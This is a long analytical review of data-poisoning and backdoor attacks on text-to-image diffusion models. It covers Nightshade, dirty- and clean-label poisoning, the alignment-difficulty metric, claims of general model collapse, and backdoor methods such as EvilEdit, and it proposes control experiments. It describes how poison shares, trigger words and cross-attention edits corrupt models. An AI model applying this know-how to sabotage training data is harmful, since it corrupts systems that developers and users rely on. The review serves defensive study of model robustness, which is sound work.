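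AD is adapted from the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much two graphs differ under the closest possible match between their points. Finding that match takes a search when nobody knows which points belong together. AD doesn't need the search because the training set already pairs each image with a text. Ding and colleagues set α to 0.8, following earlier work on graph matching, so feature AD has four times the weight of structure AD.

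### AD for four training pairs

Suppose a training set contains two pictures of dogs captioned "dog" and two of cats captioned "cat". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance between two items be 0 if they show or name the same animal and 1 otherwise. The table gives AD for this set and for three poisoned versions of it.

| Training set | Feature AD | Structure AD | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four captions are correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
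| A cat replaces one of the dogs captioned "dog" | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| One dog and one cat exchange captions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both dogs and both cats exchange captions | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the second row, one caption in four is wrong, so feature AD is 1/4. The mislabelled cat conflicts with the remaining dog, which has the same caption but looks different, and with the two correctly labelled cats, which look similar but have a different caption. The formula counts each of these three conflicts twice, once in each order, and divides by 4² = 16, so structure AD is 6/16. The total is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.275.

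The last row has the highest AD, although its captions are completely consistent. An untrained model could learn that "dog" means a cat about as easily as the usual meaning. AD is lower when only half the captions are exchanged, even though the model then can't use "dog" and "cat" to determine which animal to draw.

This ranking makes more sense for continued training, because a model that already knows what dogs look like has to unlearn it. Ding and colleagues define AD as the effort needed to update initial knowledge. For a model that continues training on new data T after learning from the original data T₀, they estimate the difficulty as

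(1 − λ) AD(T₀) + λ AD(T)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and shows how strongly the new data affect what the model already knows. They rejected the simpler method of calculating AD for both datasets together. Their 50,000 new pairs would make up only about 0.03% of a pool that included the original 170 million, so even severe poisoning would barely change the result. In practice they compare the AD of the new data alone, which avoids having to choose a value for λ.

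### What the proof covers

Ding and colleagues prove that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts if the amount of poison per concept stays the same. The proof uses the same distances of 0 and 1 as the example with dogs and cats. There are N training pairs, divided equally among C concepts, so each concept has n = N/C pairs. The attacker poisons C_P concepts. For each one, the attacker replaces m of its images with images of a destination concept, using a different destination each time. AD is then at least

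α m C_P / N + 4(1 − α) m(n − m) C_P / N²

The first term comes from feature AD and the second from structure AD. Both terms grow with C_P when m is constant. The expression gives AD exactly when every destination is also a poisoned concept, so the proof is complete in that case.

However, with m constant, poisoning more concepts also adds more poison. To see the effect of the number of concepts alone, we can keep the total amount of poison the same and spread it over more concepts.

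Take 50,000 training pairs and 1,000 concepts, so each concept has 50 pairs. Let α be 0.8 and the poison share 40%, or 20,000 pairs. If the attacker poisons 500 concepts, each gets 40 poison pairs, and the lower bound is

0.8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 × 40 × 10 × 500 / 50,000² = 0.32006

If the attacker spreads the same poison over all 1,000 concepts, each gets 20 pairs, and the bound is

0.8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 × 20 × 30 × 1,000 / 50,000² = 0.32019

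Doubling the number of concepts raises the bound by 0.00013. Increasing the poison share from 40% to 41% while still attacking 500 concepts would raise it by 0.008, about 60 times as much.

Even the small difference in AD between poisoning 500 and 1,000 concepts depends on which destinations the attacker picks. If the attacker poisons 500 concepts and picks all the destinations from the other 500, AD is 0.32019, exactly the same as with 1,000 poisoned concepts. In the proof, AD therefore depends far more on the amount of poison than on the number of poisoned concepts.

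The simplified setting also leaves out the relationships between concepts that matter for bleed-through. Any two different concepts are a distance of 1 apart, so "dog" is as far from "puppy" as it is from "truck". A concept that is neither poisoned nor a destination adds nothing to AD. If "seashell" is such a concept, its pictures match their captions, and its distances to everything else are the same among the images as among the texts. The main thing a theory of general collapse has to explain is why a model gets worse at drawing such concepts, and nothing in the proof implies that it should.

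### How hard training data might lead to meaningless pictures

Ding and colleagues offer two conjectures about how AD relates to the pictures the model generates. The first is that poisoning one concept with a small amount of data barely changes AD, so the model learns the false meaning as easily as it would learn a true one. They estimate that AD can rise by at most roughly α times the poison share, or 0.008 when 1% of the data is poison. In their single-concept runs, AD rose by even less, from 0.441 to 0.444.

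The second conjecture is about general collapse. When an attacker poisons enough concepts, the text embedding of each concept becomes associated with pictures of many things. "Bird" is associated with its own pictures and those of its destination, and is also affected by other concepts whose texts or pictures resemble either one. Ding and colleagues call this entanglement. They suggest that above some level of AD, the model no longer has the capacity to learn all these associations separately and instead learns a weighted average of the pictures, which may not look like anything.

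Conflicting captions alone are not enough to produce such averages. Suppose 60% of the pictures captioned "dog" show dogs and 40% show cats. When the latent is almost pure noise, the denoiser's best prediction is a blend of the two. As the noise decreases, the latent starts to look more like one animal, and the best prediction shifts toward that animal. Without guidance, a model that had learned this mixture perfectly would draw a clear dog about 60% of the time and a clear cat the rest of the time. To produce a meaningless picture, the model must also fail to learn the mixture, so the conjecture depends on the claim about capacity.

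The existing runs are a poor test of whether a larger model can learn more associations before it fails. SDXL's denoiser has about three times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. With 100 dirty-label attacks, SDXL was less accurate across all concepts, at 56% compared with 65%, but with 500 attacks it was more accurate, at 47% compared with 36%. The two models also have different text encoders and image decoders, so neither result can be attributed to size alone.

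A better test would use several sizes of the same model and measure how well each one learns its training pairs. If capacity is the problem, larger models should withstand more poison, and a damaged model should not improve when developers train it longer on the same poisoned data. If longer training helps, the original training may have stopped while the model's old and new associations were still in conflict.

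Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, developed a similar explanation for backdoor attacks, in which someone fine-tunes a model to draw the wrong thing only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. They identify two sources of damage. First, a single concept may be trained toward several incompatible targets, especially when attackers who don't know about each other choose the same word. Second, the cross-attention patterns of different poisoned concepts may overlap, so the model can no longer match each word to its own part of the picture.

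Only the overlap in cross-attention could explain the damage to "seashell". Ding and colleagues paired each poisoned concept with pictures of just one other concept, and they did not deliberately pair untouched concepts with wrong pictures. Overlap also fits their test with "a photo of dog wearing hat", in which the attention maps for "dog" and "hat" became nearly identical.

Wang and colleagues also express their explanation mathematically. They measure the mismatch between a text and an image as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the same kind of distance that feature AD uses. In their equation, the model's attention changes by a weighted sum of the gradients from all the poisoned concepts. This sum is not necessarily harmful, because changes in different directions can partly cancel out, and the equation does not show how large the total must be before the pictures fail.

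### AD in the poisoned models

Ding and colleagues calculated AD for each training set and compared it with the resulting model's accuracy. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with accuracy averaged over poisoned and untouched concepts.

| Type of poison | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Feature AD | Structure AD | AD | Accuracy, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
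| None | 0 | 0% | 0.514 | 0.1493 | 0.441 | 90% |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.551 | 0.1475 | 0.470 | 65% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.608 | 0.1463 | 0.515 | 43% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.1440 | 0.592 | 36% |
| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.520 | 0.1478 | 0.446 | 73% |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.531 | 0.1445 | 0.453 | 62% |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.547 | 0.1369 | 0.465 | 57% |

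For both types of poison, AD rises and accuracy falls as the number of poisoned concepts increases. Ding and colleagues describe the relationship as strong and take it as support for their theory.

But feature AD rises in a straight line with the poison share. For dirty-label poison, it is almost exactly

0.514 + 0.4725 × poison share

Feature AD is an average over all the training pairs, so it should rise in a straight line with the share of dirty-label pairs, regardless of the number of concepts. Clean pairs have an average distance of 0.514 and dirty-label pairs about 0.99. This gives a feature AD of 0.552 at a share of 8% and 0.609 at 20%, each within 0.001 of the measured value.

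This also explains a result for rarer words. When the researchers poisoned 500 less common nouns, AD was 0.599, nearly the same as the 0.592 for common ones, and a similar share of pictures was usable. They present this as further evidence of a link between AD and performance. But both training sets were 40% poison, so their AD values would have been similar whether or not AD had anything to do with the damage.

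Structure AD is the part of the formula that could capture entanglement between concepts, but it fell slightly as Ding and colleagues poisoned more concepts. They suggest two reasons. The attacks had random destinations, so their effects on the structure may have partly cancelled out. Clean data also has a complicated structure, and the poison pairs may have been more consistent than the clean pairs they replaced. They also found that individual clean-label poison pairs contributed about as much to structure AD as clean pairs did.

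These explanations for the fall are plausible, but they leave the theory without a measure of entanglement. With 500 dirty-label attacks, feature AD accounted for the whole increase in AD, while structure AD reduced it by about 0.001. For clean-label poison, whether AD rises depends on α. If α were below about 0.27, the training set's AD would have been lower with 500 attacks than with none. Ding and colleagues also calculated AD with α = 0.5, and it still rose.

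### Where AD and accuracy disagree

Clean-label poison is a harder test of AD. After 100 clean-label attacks, AD rose only from 0.441 to 0.446, but accuracy fell from 90% to 73%. Poisoning a single concept at a 1% share raised AD almost as much, to 0.444, yet the model still drew 83% of untouched concepts correctly, compared with 72% after the 100 attacks.

AD also ranks some of the models incorrectly. The model with 500 clean-label attacks had a lower AD than the one with 100 dirty-label attacks (0.465 compared with 0.470), even though it was less accurate (57% compared with 65%).

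The likely reason is that CLIP analyses the finished clean-label picture, which fits its caption, while the denoiser works from a latent that doesn't. Researchers might improve AD by calculating its distances from latents, but they would need a way to compare latents with text.

Across the seven Stable Diffusion 1.5 models in the table, accuracy has a correlation of −0.85 with AD and −0.80 with poison share. With only seven models, this difference is too small to show that AD predicts the damage better than poison share does.

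AD depends only on the training data, so it cannot explain differences between models trained on the same data. At an AD of 0.592, accuracy across all concepts was 36% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 47% for SDXL and 72% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The models trained from scratch had almost the same AD values as the fine-tuned ones, but their share of usable images rose slightly between 250 and 500 poisoned concepts, even though AD increased from 0.516 to 0.592.

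In the CIFAR10 models, feature AD equaled the share of poisoned data, because Ding and colleagues gave each correct caption a distance of 0 and each wrong one a distance of 1. Poisoning all ten classes raised AD by 0.295, about twice the increase from 500 dirty-label attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yet Ding and colleagues concluded that the CIFAR10 model did not collapse. The two increases are only roughly comparable because the scales differ, but a large rise in AD is evidently not enough to cause general collapse.

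The highest AD in any run was 0.773, for the ImageNet set with 100 poisoned classes. Structure AD was 0.126 before and after that attack. This case resembles the example in which both dogs and both cats exchanged captions. Every label was wrong, so the data contained many false associations but few contradictory ones.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Ding and colleagues point out that their theory cannot give the level of AD at which a model fails, because that level depends on the model's architecture and its embedding spaces. Without a known threshold, the collapse conjecture is hard to disprove, because a model that keeps working at a high AD may have a higher threshold.

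They also warn against comparing AD values between datasets, because the distances are distributed differently in each. Clean ImageNet data has a lower AD (0.354) than clean LAION-Aesthetics data (0.441), but this doesn't show that ImageNet is easier to learn.

Finally, the researchers' formulas apply to training a clean model on poisoned data, not to repairing it afterward. A damaged model starts with distorted associations, so AD would need a different measure of initial knowledge. The researchers expected repair to take more data than the damage had, but they did not calculate an AD for their repair runs.

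### Wrong captions that did not ruin a model

If a high feature AD were enough to damage a model, randomly swapping captions should damage it too. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* by training more than 50 models on ImageNet and on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Their main models used the same latent diffusion design as Stable Diffusion and started with an untrained denoiser. For CC3M, they swapped captions between randomly chosen images, so that between 0% and 20% of the captions were wrong. They then generated 50,000 images from COCO captions with each model.

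A few wrong captions improved the results. Models trained with up to 7.5% of captions swapped had better FIDs and CLIP scores than a model trained on the original data, and their pictures were more varied. As the share increased further, almost all the measures got worse, although some stayed better than the clean model's. Slightly corrupted models also did better than the clean model after further training to follow outlines or other visual guides.

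Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each class of images follows a bell-shaped distribution. A little noise in the caption embeddings keeps the trained model from just reproducing its training examples, so its output covers more of the true range of images. Their proof assumes random noise in the embeddings, while their experiments swapped captions, so the proof applies to the experiments only indirectly.

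Judging by AD, we would not have expected this improvement. If a swapped caption fits its image about as badly as a dirty-label one does, swapping 7.5% of captions would raise feature AD by about 0.035. The 100 dirty-label attacks by Ding and colleagues raised it by a similar amount, 0.037, and accuracy on untouched concepts fell from 76% to 64% in their model trained from scratch.

The opposite results could arise because Chen and colleagues trained their text encoder as well as the denoiser, used a different dataset, and measured quality in other ways. The type of error may matter too. After random swaps, the wrong pictures for "bird" show many different things, so correct pictures of birds are still by far the most common. In a poisoning attack, they all show chandeliers. Feature AD is about the same in both cases because it measures how badly each caption fits its picture, but not whether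 the wrong pictures show the same thing.

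## Is it the number of concepts or the amount of bad data?

The published experiments can't answer this directly, because attacking more concepts always meant adding more poison. Shan and colleagues made 100 poison images for each concept, so an attack on 500 concepts used five times as many images as an attack on 100. Ding and colleagues set the amount for each concept at 0.08% of the training set, which gives

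poison share = 0.08% × number of concepts

The share of bad data was therefore 8% with 100 concepts and 40% with 500. Because this share is exactly proportional to the number of concepts, no reanalysis of these runs can separate their effects.

Ding and colleagues replaced clean pairs with poisoned ones, so the amount of clean data changed too. This probably matters less, because Shan and colleagues kept the clean data constant and still found severe damage. They also found that a model trained from scratch on one million clean pairs had an FID of 17.5, compared with 16.8 for one trained on all 3.3 million.

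Developers have more reason to worry if general collapse depends on the number of poisoned concepts, because many people who each poison a different word could then ruin a model with little poison overall. If it depends on the amount of poison instead, an attacker has to supply a large part of the training data.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could hold the total amount of poison constant and divide it among different numbers of concepts. The table lists six combinations for this experiment, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label poison and 50,000 training pairs. Ding and colleagues have already run two of them, and the table gives the model's accuracy on untouched concepts for those two.

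| Concepts poisoned | 4,000 poison pairs (8%) | 20,000 poison pairs (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 images each | 2,000 images each |
| 100 | 40 images each (accuracy 66%) | 200 images each |
| 500 | 8 images each | 40 images each (accuracy 34%) |

Accuracy should be the same down each column if only the amount of bad data matters, and the same across each row if only the number of concepts matters. For 500 concepts with 8 images each, we would expect 66% accuracy if only the amount matters and 34% if only the number of concepts does. For 100 concepts with 200 images each, we would expect the reverse.

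Two more training runs could therefore tell these simple explanations apart. Accuracy on untouched concepts had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across the five single-concept models that Ding and colleagues trained, so a gap of 32 points would be obvious.

Under the alignment difficulty (AD) theory, the amount of bad data should matter more than the number of concepts, because spreading a fixed amount of poison over twice as many concepts barely changes AD. But eight images per concept may be too few to change what the model draws for a word. If so, the most harmful attack would poison an intermediate number of concepts, with enough images per concept to have an effect.

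Bleed-through could also look like an effect of the number of concepts. By the earlier estimate for SDXL, 100 Nightshade images aimed at one word did as much damage as fully corrupting 22 concepts, and 300 images did as much as corrupting 42. Splitting 300 images evenly among three words could therefore do as much damage as corrupting 66 concepts, rather than 42, even if the model as a whole never failed.

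To rule this out, the researchers could choose all the poisoned concepts from a few subjects, such as animals, food and clothing, and test every model on different subjects, such as buildings and landscapes.

### Comparisons between existing runs

Neither Shan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues ran this experiment, but some of their results bear on it.

After Ding and colleagues attacked 500 rarer nouns, 39.2% of images of untouched concepts were usable, compared with 37.5% after they attacked the 500 most common nouns. With five images for each of 500 nouns, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

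This result fits both explanations equally well, because both attacks covered 500 concepts and both training sets were 40% poison. It does count against the idea that the model fails because the attack corrupts the words that captions use most. The individual attacks on rare words should also have worked better, because those words have fewer clean pictures to counteract the poison, yet the untouched words were no worse off.

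The runs by Shan and colleagues are more useful to compare because their two training sets differed greatly in size. The table uses the earlier scale, where 0% is the same model without poison and 100% is random noise.

| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Decline, CLIP score | Decline, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 100 | 9% or 17% | 46% | 39% |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 9% | 82% | 84% |
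| Trained from scratch | 100 | 1% | 18% | 16% |

The model trained from scratch with 1,000 poisoned concepts declined about twice as far as SDXL with 100, although poisoned data made up no larger a share of its training set, so the share alone can't explain the difference. But when both models had 100 poisoned concepts, SDXL declined more than twice as far, so the number of concepts can't fully explain the results either.

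These comparisons are also between different models, and a model trained from scratch may be easier to damage. Moreover, 1,000 attacks used 100,000 poison images, while 100 attacks used only 10,000. If the damage depends on the total number of poison images rather than their share, the amount could still explain why 1,000 attacks did more damage.

The ImageNet runs seem to support the number of concepts as the cause. Poisoning ten classes, with 10% of the data poisoned, lowered accuracy on untouched classes by one percentage point. Poisoning 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 8% of the data poisoned, lowered accuracy on untouched concepts by 24 points. However, the ImageNet model may have been harder to disturb, because Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 5,000 images. Even attacks on a single concept in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1% of the data poisoned, were followed by a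 loss of 7 points, which is larger than the loss in the ImageNet runs.

### Why 5% poison did so much damage

The results from models trained from scratch are the hardest to explain by the amount of poison. When Shan and colleagues attacked 500 concepts with a poison share of about 5%, the CLIP score fell roughly 60% of the way to the score for random noise. Ding and colleagues also attacked 500 concepts, with a poison share of 13% or 40%, but about half of their model's images of untouched concepts were still correct.

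We can put the two results on roughly the same scale. Ding and colleagues report that CLIP scores for their unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 model had a mean of 0.273 and a standard deviation of 0.0276. If other models' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a drop in accuracy from 76% to 52% means the average score fell by about 0.019. The table compares this with the fall that Shan and colleagues measured, and makes the same comparison for SDXL.

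| Model, 500 concepts poisoned | Fall in CLIP score, Shan and colleagues | Estimated fall, Ding and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.07 | 0.019 | 3.8 |
| SDXL | 0.12 | 0.035 | 3.5 |

The fall was nearly four times as large in both models that Shan and colleagues trained. For SDXL, the poison shares in the two studies were similar, so something else must account for most of the difference, possibly the test prompts, the version of CLIP, or the Nightshade images. If the same factor applies to training from scratch, the two studies agree fairly well there too, even though poison made up a far smaller share of the data in one of them.

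All four runs had 500 poisoned concepts, so this suggests that the number of concepts matters more than the share of bad data. The estimate is rough, though. A damaged model's scores are probably more spread out than an unpoisoned model's, because some prompts fail completely while others still work.

The damage at 5% may also have a simpler explanation. For the 121 concepts that Shan and colleagues attacked individually, the clean training data contained an average of 2,260 related pairs. They found that an attack needs about 2% as much poison as related clean data, or about 45 images for an average concept. With 100 images each, most of the 500 attacks should have succeeded, and each would have had its own bleed-through. A COCO caption usually names several things, so it would often include at least one damaged word. The scores could then fall sharply even if the model as a whole had not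 failed, and the overall share of poison would matter less than the ratio of poisoned to clean images for each word.

### Was the unpoisoned model a fair comparison?

The size of the reported damage depends on the model used for comparison. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 90% accuracy because of how Ding and colleagues set their CLIP threshold, so the figure doesn't show how well the model generates images.

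A pass mark can also make small changes look large. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an average fall of 0.009 in the CLIP score would lower accuracy from 90% to 83%. The extra failures would mostly be pictures that had barely passed before, and a person might not notice the difference.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, is a more serious concern. Ding and colleagues report a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ for their poisoned models, following Shan and colleagues. For training in general, they refer to the released Stable Diffusion method and the settings of Rombach and colleagues. They don't say whether they trained the unpoisoned models at the same rate as the poisoned ones. If they used a lower rate for the unpoisoned models, some of the apparent poison damage would come from the difference in learning rate.

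For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the single-concept attacks can serve as a control for the training settings. Their training data was 99% clean, and accuracy on untouched concepts was 83%, a loss of 7 points. With 500 dirty-label attacks, the model lost 56 points. Even if the training settings caused the whole 7-point loss, the other 49 points would still be severe damage. The control is rough because the single-concept runs may have used a smaller training set.

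The other models have no such control, and their results look more suspicious. When Ding and colleagues attacked 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images that passed the test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%. It was 28% with 250 concepts and 29% with 500. If poison caused this drop, five times as much poison should have made it worse. The pattern fits a problem shared by all the poisoned runs, such as one with the learning rate. The researchers' own explanation, an image decoder that handles unusual latents poorly, could also produce a sudden drop, but only if 100 attacks were enough to trigger the full effect.

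SDXL shows a weaker version of the same pattern, since most of its accuracy loss had already occurred with 100 concepts. Fine-tuning both models on clean data at 4 × 10⁻⁵ would show how much of the initial drop comes from the poison.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the dirty-label images, so with 500 poisoned concepts, 40% of the training pictures came from an AI model. Training on generated pictures could itself cause some of the damage, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Yoon and colleagues found that a model can train on its own output for a few rounds before it visibly declines, and Nightshade images, which start as ordinary pictures, also did a lot of damage. Still, a good control would use the same generated pictures with correct captions, such as "chandelier" instead of "bird" for a picture of a chandelier.

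### Is an FID of 49 close to noise?

The FID scores in Shan and colleagues' table can be compared only with each other. A poisoned SDXL scored 47.4 there, which seems almost as bad as the 49.4 for random noise. Wu and colleagues, who also used COCO captions, measured an FID of 160.3 for a version of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 50 images, more than three times Shan and colleagues' score for noise. Wu and colleagues' unpoisoned model scored 40.4, compared with 15.0 for unpoisoned SDXL, so differences in method may explain some of the gap of more than 100 points, but probably not all of it.

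The formula for FID gives another reason for doubt. An image classifier should respond in nearly the same way to every picture of random noise, so the covariance of its features would be close to zero. The FID would then be about

‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C_w)

where m is the average feature vector for noise, and m_w and C_w are the mean and covariance for real photographs. The second term is the total variance of the real photographs' features. Noise could score 49.4 only if that variance was below about 49, even before counting the distance between the averages. Anyone with the COCO images and the classifier could check this without generating any pictures. Until someone does, it is safer not to compare these scores with FIDs from other studies.

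The CLIP scores support the claim better, since SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts scored almost as low as noise. But a sharp picture of the wrong thing may also score that low, so the example pictures from Shan and colleagues are important evidence that SDXL's output had become meaningless and not just wrong.

### Wrong captions scattered at random

The harm seems to depend on more than the amount of bad data. When Chen and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the captions, their model's results improved, but a similar share of Nightshade images more than doubled FID in the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch. That model is the closest comparison because it has the same basic design and also learned from CC3M images.

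Other differences between the two studies are very unlikely to explain why one found large damage and the other an improvement, so the kind of error must matter as well as the amount.

Random errors are spread much more thinly across concepts than deliberate poison. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 concepts, including "dog", with 40 pictures each, so that 8% of a training set of 50,000 pairs is poisoned. If "dog" is as common as in LAION-Aesthetic, the remaining 46,000 clean pairs include about 46 for "dog". Nearly half of the "dog" pictures are then wrong, and they all show the same wrong thing. If 8% of captions were swapped at random instead, only about 4 of 50 dog pictures would be wrong, and they would probably show four different things.

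Chen and colleagues also tried less random errors. In one set of ImageNet models, they changed labels only within the classes that overlap with CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of labelled images. In another test, they had GPT-4 rewrite captions to make them inaccurate to varying degrees. They also trained a fast image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closer to continued training than their other models are. Slight corruption improved the results in all these cases. Because the label changes concentrated the errors in certain classes but still chose the wrong labels at random, their result suggests that, at least when errors are few, concentrating them may do little harm unless they are also consistent with one another.

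Automatic captioning introduces another kind of error, in which captions mention objects that the images do not show. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 400,000 images with captions from two captioning models. They used GPT-4o to check a sample of 1,000 images for this error.

| Source of captions | Average words | Objects named per caption | Objects not in the picture |
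|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B-v1.6 | 118 | 6.5 | 17% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 20% |
| Original web captions | 10 | 2.1 | 19% |

If the errors were independent, about 70% of the LLaVA captions and 76% of the Share-Captioner captions would name at least one object that isn't in the image. Developers still routinely train on such captions. For example, Yu and colleagues note that the text-to-image model PixArt-Sigma was trained on Share-Captioner's descriptions. Evidently, a training set can contain many captions with mistakes without ruining the model, as long as most of each caption is right.

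These errors still do harm, however. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on different sets of captions, caption quality continued to affect its output. The errors also weren't entirely random. The captioning model tended to be more confident about the false words when given only the preceding text, without the picture, which suggests that it was adding things that usually appear in such descriptions. A mistake that a captioning model makes repeatedly could act more like poison than a random swap does.

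The linear model of cross-attention suggests why random swaps do so little harm to other words. If a dog and a truck exchange captions, training moves "dog" towards trucks and "truck" towards dogs. A third word whose embedding overlaps equally with both gets two opposite changes, which cancel. If an attacker turns dogs into cats without also turning cats into dogs, the third word gets only one change, and nothing cancels it.

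Attacks that redirect many concepts to random destinations should also partly cancel. For a fixed amount of poison, the net change to a distant word would shrink with the square root of the number of concepts, so spreading the poison over 100 times as many concepts would reduce the change by a factor of ten. If the number of concepts caused general collapse, we would expect the change to grow instead. But a real denoiser is not linear, so conflicting changes that cancel on average may still disrupt it.

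A run with 4,000 randomly mismatched captions would therefore be a useful addition to the fixed-poison experiment. If it lowered accuracy on untouched concepts to about 66%, as 100 dirty-label attacks did with the same number of bad pairs, the amount of bad data would be the better explanation. If it did little damage, the harm would depend on having many wrong pictures that are consistent with one another.

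## Has anyone outside the original group seen general collapse?

As of December 2026, no one outside the University of Chicago appears to have published a direct repetition of the experiment. That would mean training a model on ordinary data mixed with poison for hundreds of everyday words, then testing it on words that nobody attacked. The only published runs are in the Nightshade paper and a paper by Ding and colleagues, both from Chicago and with largely the same authors.

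### Outside runs of Nightshade

Researchers at Korea University, Microsoft and KAIST, a South Korean university, have repeated the attack on single concepts. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more robust image encoder would resist poisoning, using an ordinary encoder for comparison. They used the official Nightshade code but changed the rule limiting how much it can alter an image.

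They fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic. In one series of experiments, they used 100 poison images, or about 1%. They attacked eight concepts, apparently one per model, pairing, for example, "cake" with cars and "hat" with horses. They then generated 100 images from each model with the prompt "A photo of" followed by the poisoned word, and counted the attack as successful when the CLIP score fell below 0.25. With the ordinary encoder, the attack succeeded easily even at low poison shares.

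Lee and colleagues' results show that Nightshade can corrupt a single word when other researchers run it. They used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of Ding and colleagues' rate, so the attack on one word does not depend on unusually large training steps. But they report results only for the poisoned words, so we can't tell whether other prompts suffered.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the previous paper, had less success with Nightshade in *Silent Branding Attack*. When they used one fixed picture of a cat as the destination for "dog", the model reproduced that picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. For "A photo of a dog playing in the pool", it produced the same cat and no pool. When they used varied pictures of cats, the attack either failed or made the images much worse.

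The Chicago group, by contrast, showed cats in the scenes and styles that their prompts described. Jang and colleagues do not say how many poison images they used, so it is hard to explain the difference. They describe the loss of image quality only for an attack on one concept and do not report tests of unrelated words, so it is unclear whether the loss is a step towards general collapse.

Some people who train models themselves also doubt that Nightshade works. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models* (2024), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Nightshade images did not harm a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights that a user trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The post does not give the number of images or concepts. It also describes Nightshade mainly as an attack on captioning software, but the attack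 works through the image encoder. Even a careful version of this test would provide little evidence about general collapse, because people usually train a LoRA on one subject or style.

Directly repeating Ding and colleagues' experiment would not be much harder than what Lee and colleagues did. Ding and colleagues used 50,000 training pairs, five times as many as Lee and colleagues, but their dirty-label attack needs only ordinary pictures with the wrong captions.

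### Hidden triggers in *Awakening the Hydra*

Outside the Chicago group, the best evidence of widespread damage comes from related attacks. Wu and colleagues saw FID rise to 160 after poisoning a single word, but they trained only on poisoned data. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang et al., May 2026) is more relevant because it involves hundreds of concepts. Wang and colleagues work at Yangzhou, Nanjing, Chongqing and Southeast universities in China.

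In one of their backdoor attacks, "a photo of sunglass" should still produce sunglasses, but putting a secret trigger, a rare word, before "sunglass" should produce a sandwich. Someone who poisons "sunglass" with Nightshade wants the ordinary prompt to fail. A backdoor attacker can also change the model directly before sharing it, while a Nightshade user can only post images and hope that a developer trains on them.

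General collapse is an obstacle for a backdoor attacker, because people would stop using a model that produces nonsense. Wang and colleagues developed a method to avoid it and compared it with five existing attacks, including Nightshade. In their main tests, eight attackers altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, each starting from the model the previous one had produced. Together, they added 50, 150, 250 or 500 concept pairs, each a word and its destination. All the methods had the same poisoning budget, but the paper does not report the number of altered images or their share of the training data.

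The table shows results for the existing attacks on prompts without triggers, using concepts from LAION. Accuracy is the share of images that people judged to match the prompt. The original model had an accuracy of 100% and an FID of 18.7.

| Attack | Accuracy, 50 pairs | Accuracy, 500 pairs | FID, 50 pairs | FID, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 91% | 81% | 21.4 | 22.5 |
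| Nightshade | 83% | 59% | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| BAGM | 75% | 58% | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| EvilEdit | 60% | 22% | 40.1 | 80.9 |
| VillanDiffusion | 36% | 30% | 20.7 | 23.2 |

With Nightshade, accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with 500 pairs than with 50. People judged 100 images per model, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The eight rounds of training alone cannot explain it, because the chain with 50 pairs also had eight rounds.

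However, this result does not replicate general collapse. Wang and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the attacked words without their triggers, rather than on unattacked words. The false meaning of "sunglass" with its trigger may have spread to "sunglass" without it. FID was also no higher with 500 pairs than with 50, whereas it more than tripled in the SDXL model in which the Chicago group poisoned 500 concepts.

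Wang and colleagues evidently adapted Nightshade, which originally had no triggers, to use them, but they do not explain how. With 500 pairs, 87% of images from prompts with triggers showed the destination concept, and 59% of images from prompts without triggers showed the original concept. These figures add up to 146%, so they can't describe the same prompts unless many images showed both concepts. The researchers also divided the 500 pairs among eight attackers, so each round of training added only about 63 pairs.

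### The damage from EvilEdit

EvilEdit did the most damage as the number of concepts grew. With 500 pairs, only 22% of images matched prompts without triggers, and FID was more than four times that of the original model. This is the closest result to general collapse from outside Chicago, although the 22% figure has the same limitation as Nightshade's accuracy figure.

EvilEdit changes the cross-attention matrices directly, without training images, much like the closed-form methods for erasing concepts. The result therefore supports the idea that many changes to these shared matrices can ruin a model's output. It does not show that poisoned training data would do the same, since ordinary training also includes clean pairs that help repair the damage.

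VillanDiffusion shows that low accuracy can have causes other than hundreds of competing false meanings. Its triggers produced the destination in at most 2% of images, so the model had hardly learned any of the false meanings. Yet accuracy on prompts without triggers was already down to 36% with 50 pairs, and it fell only to 30% with 500.

### How reliable are these figures?
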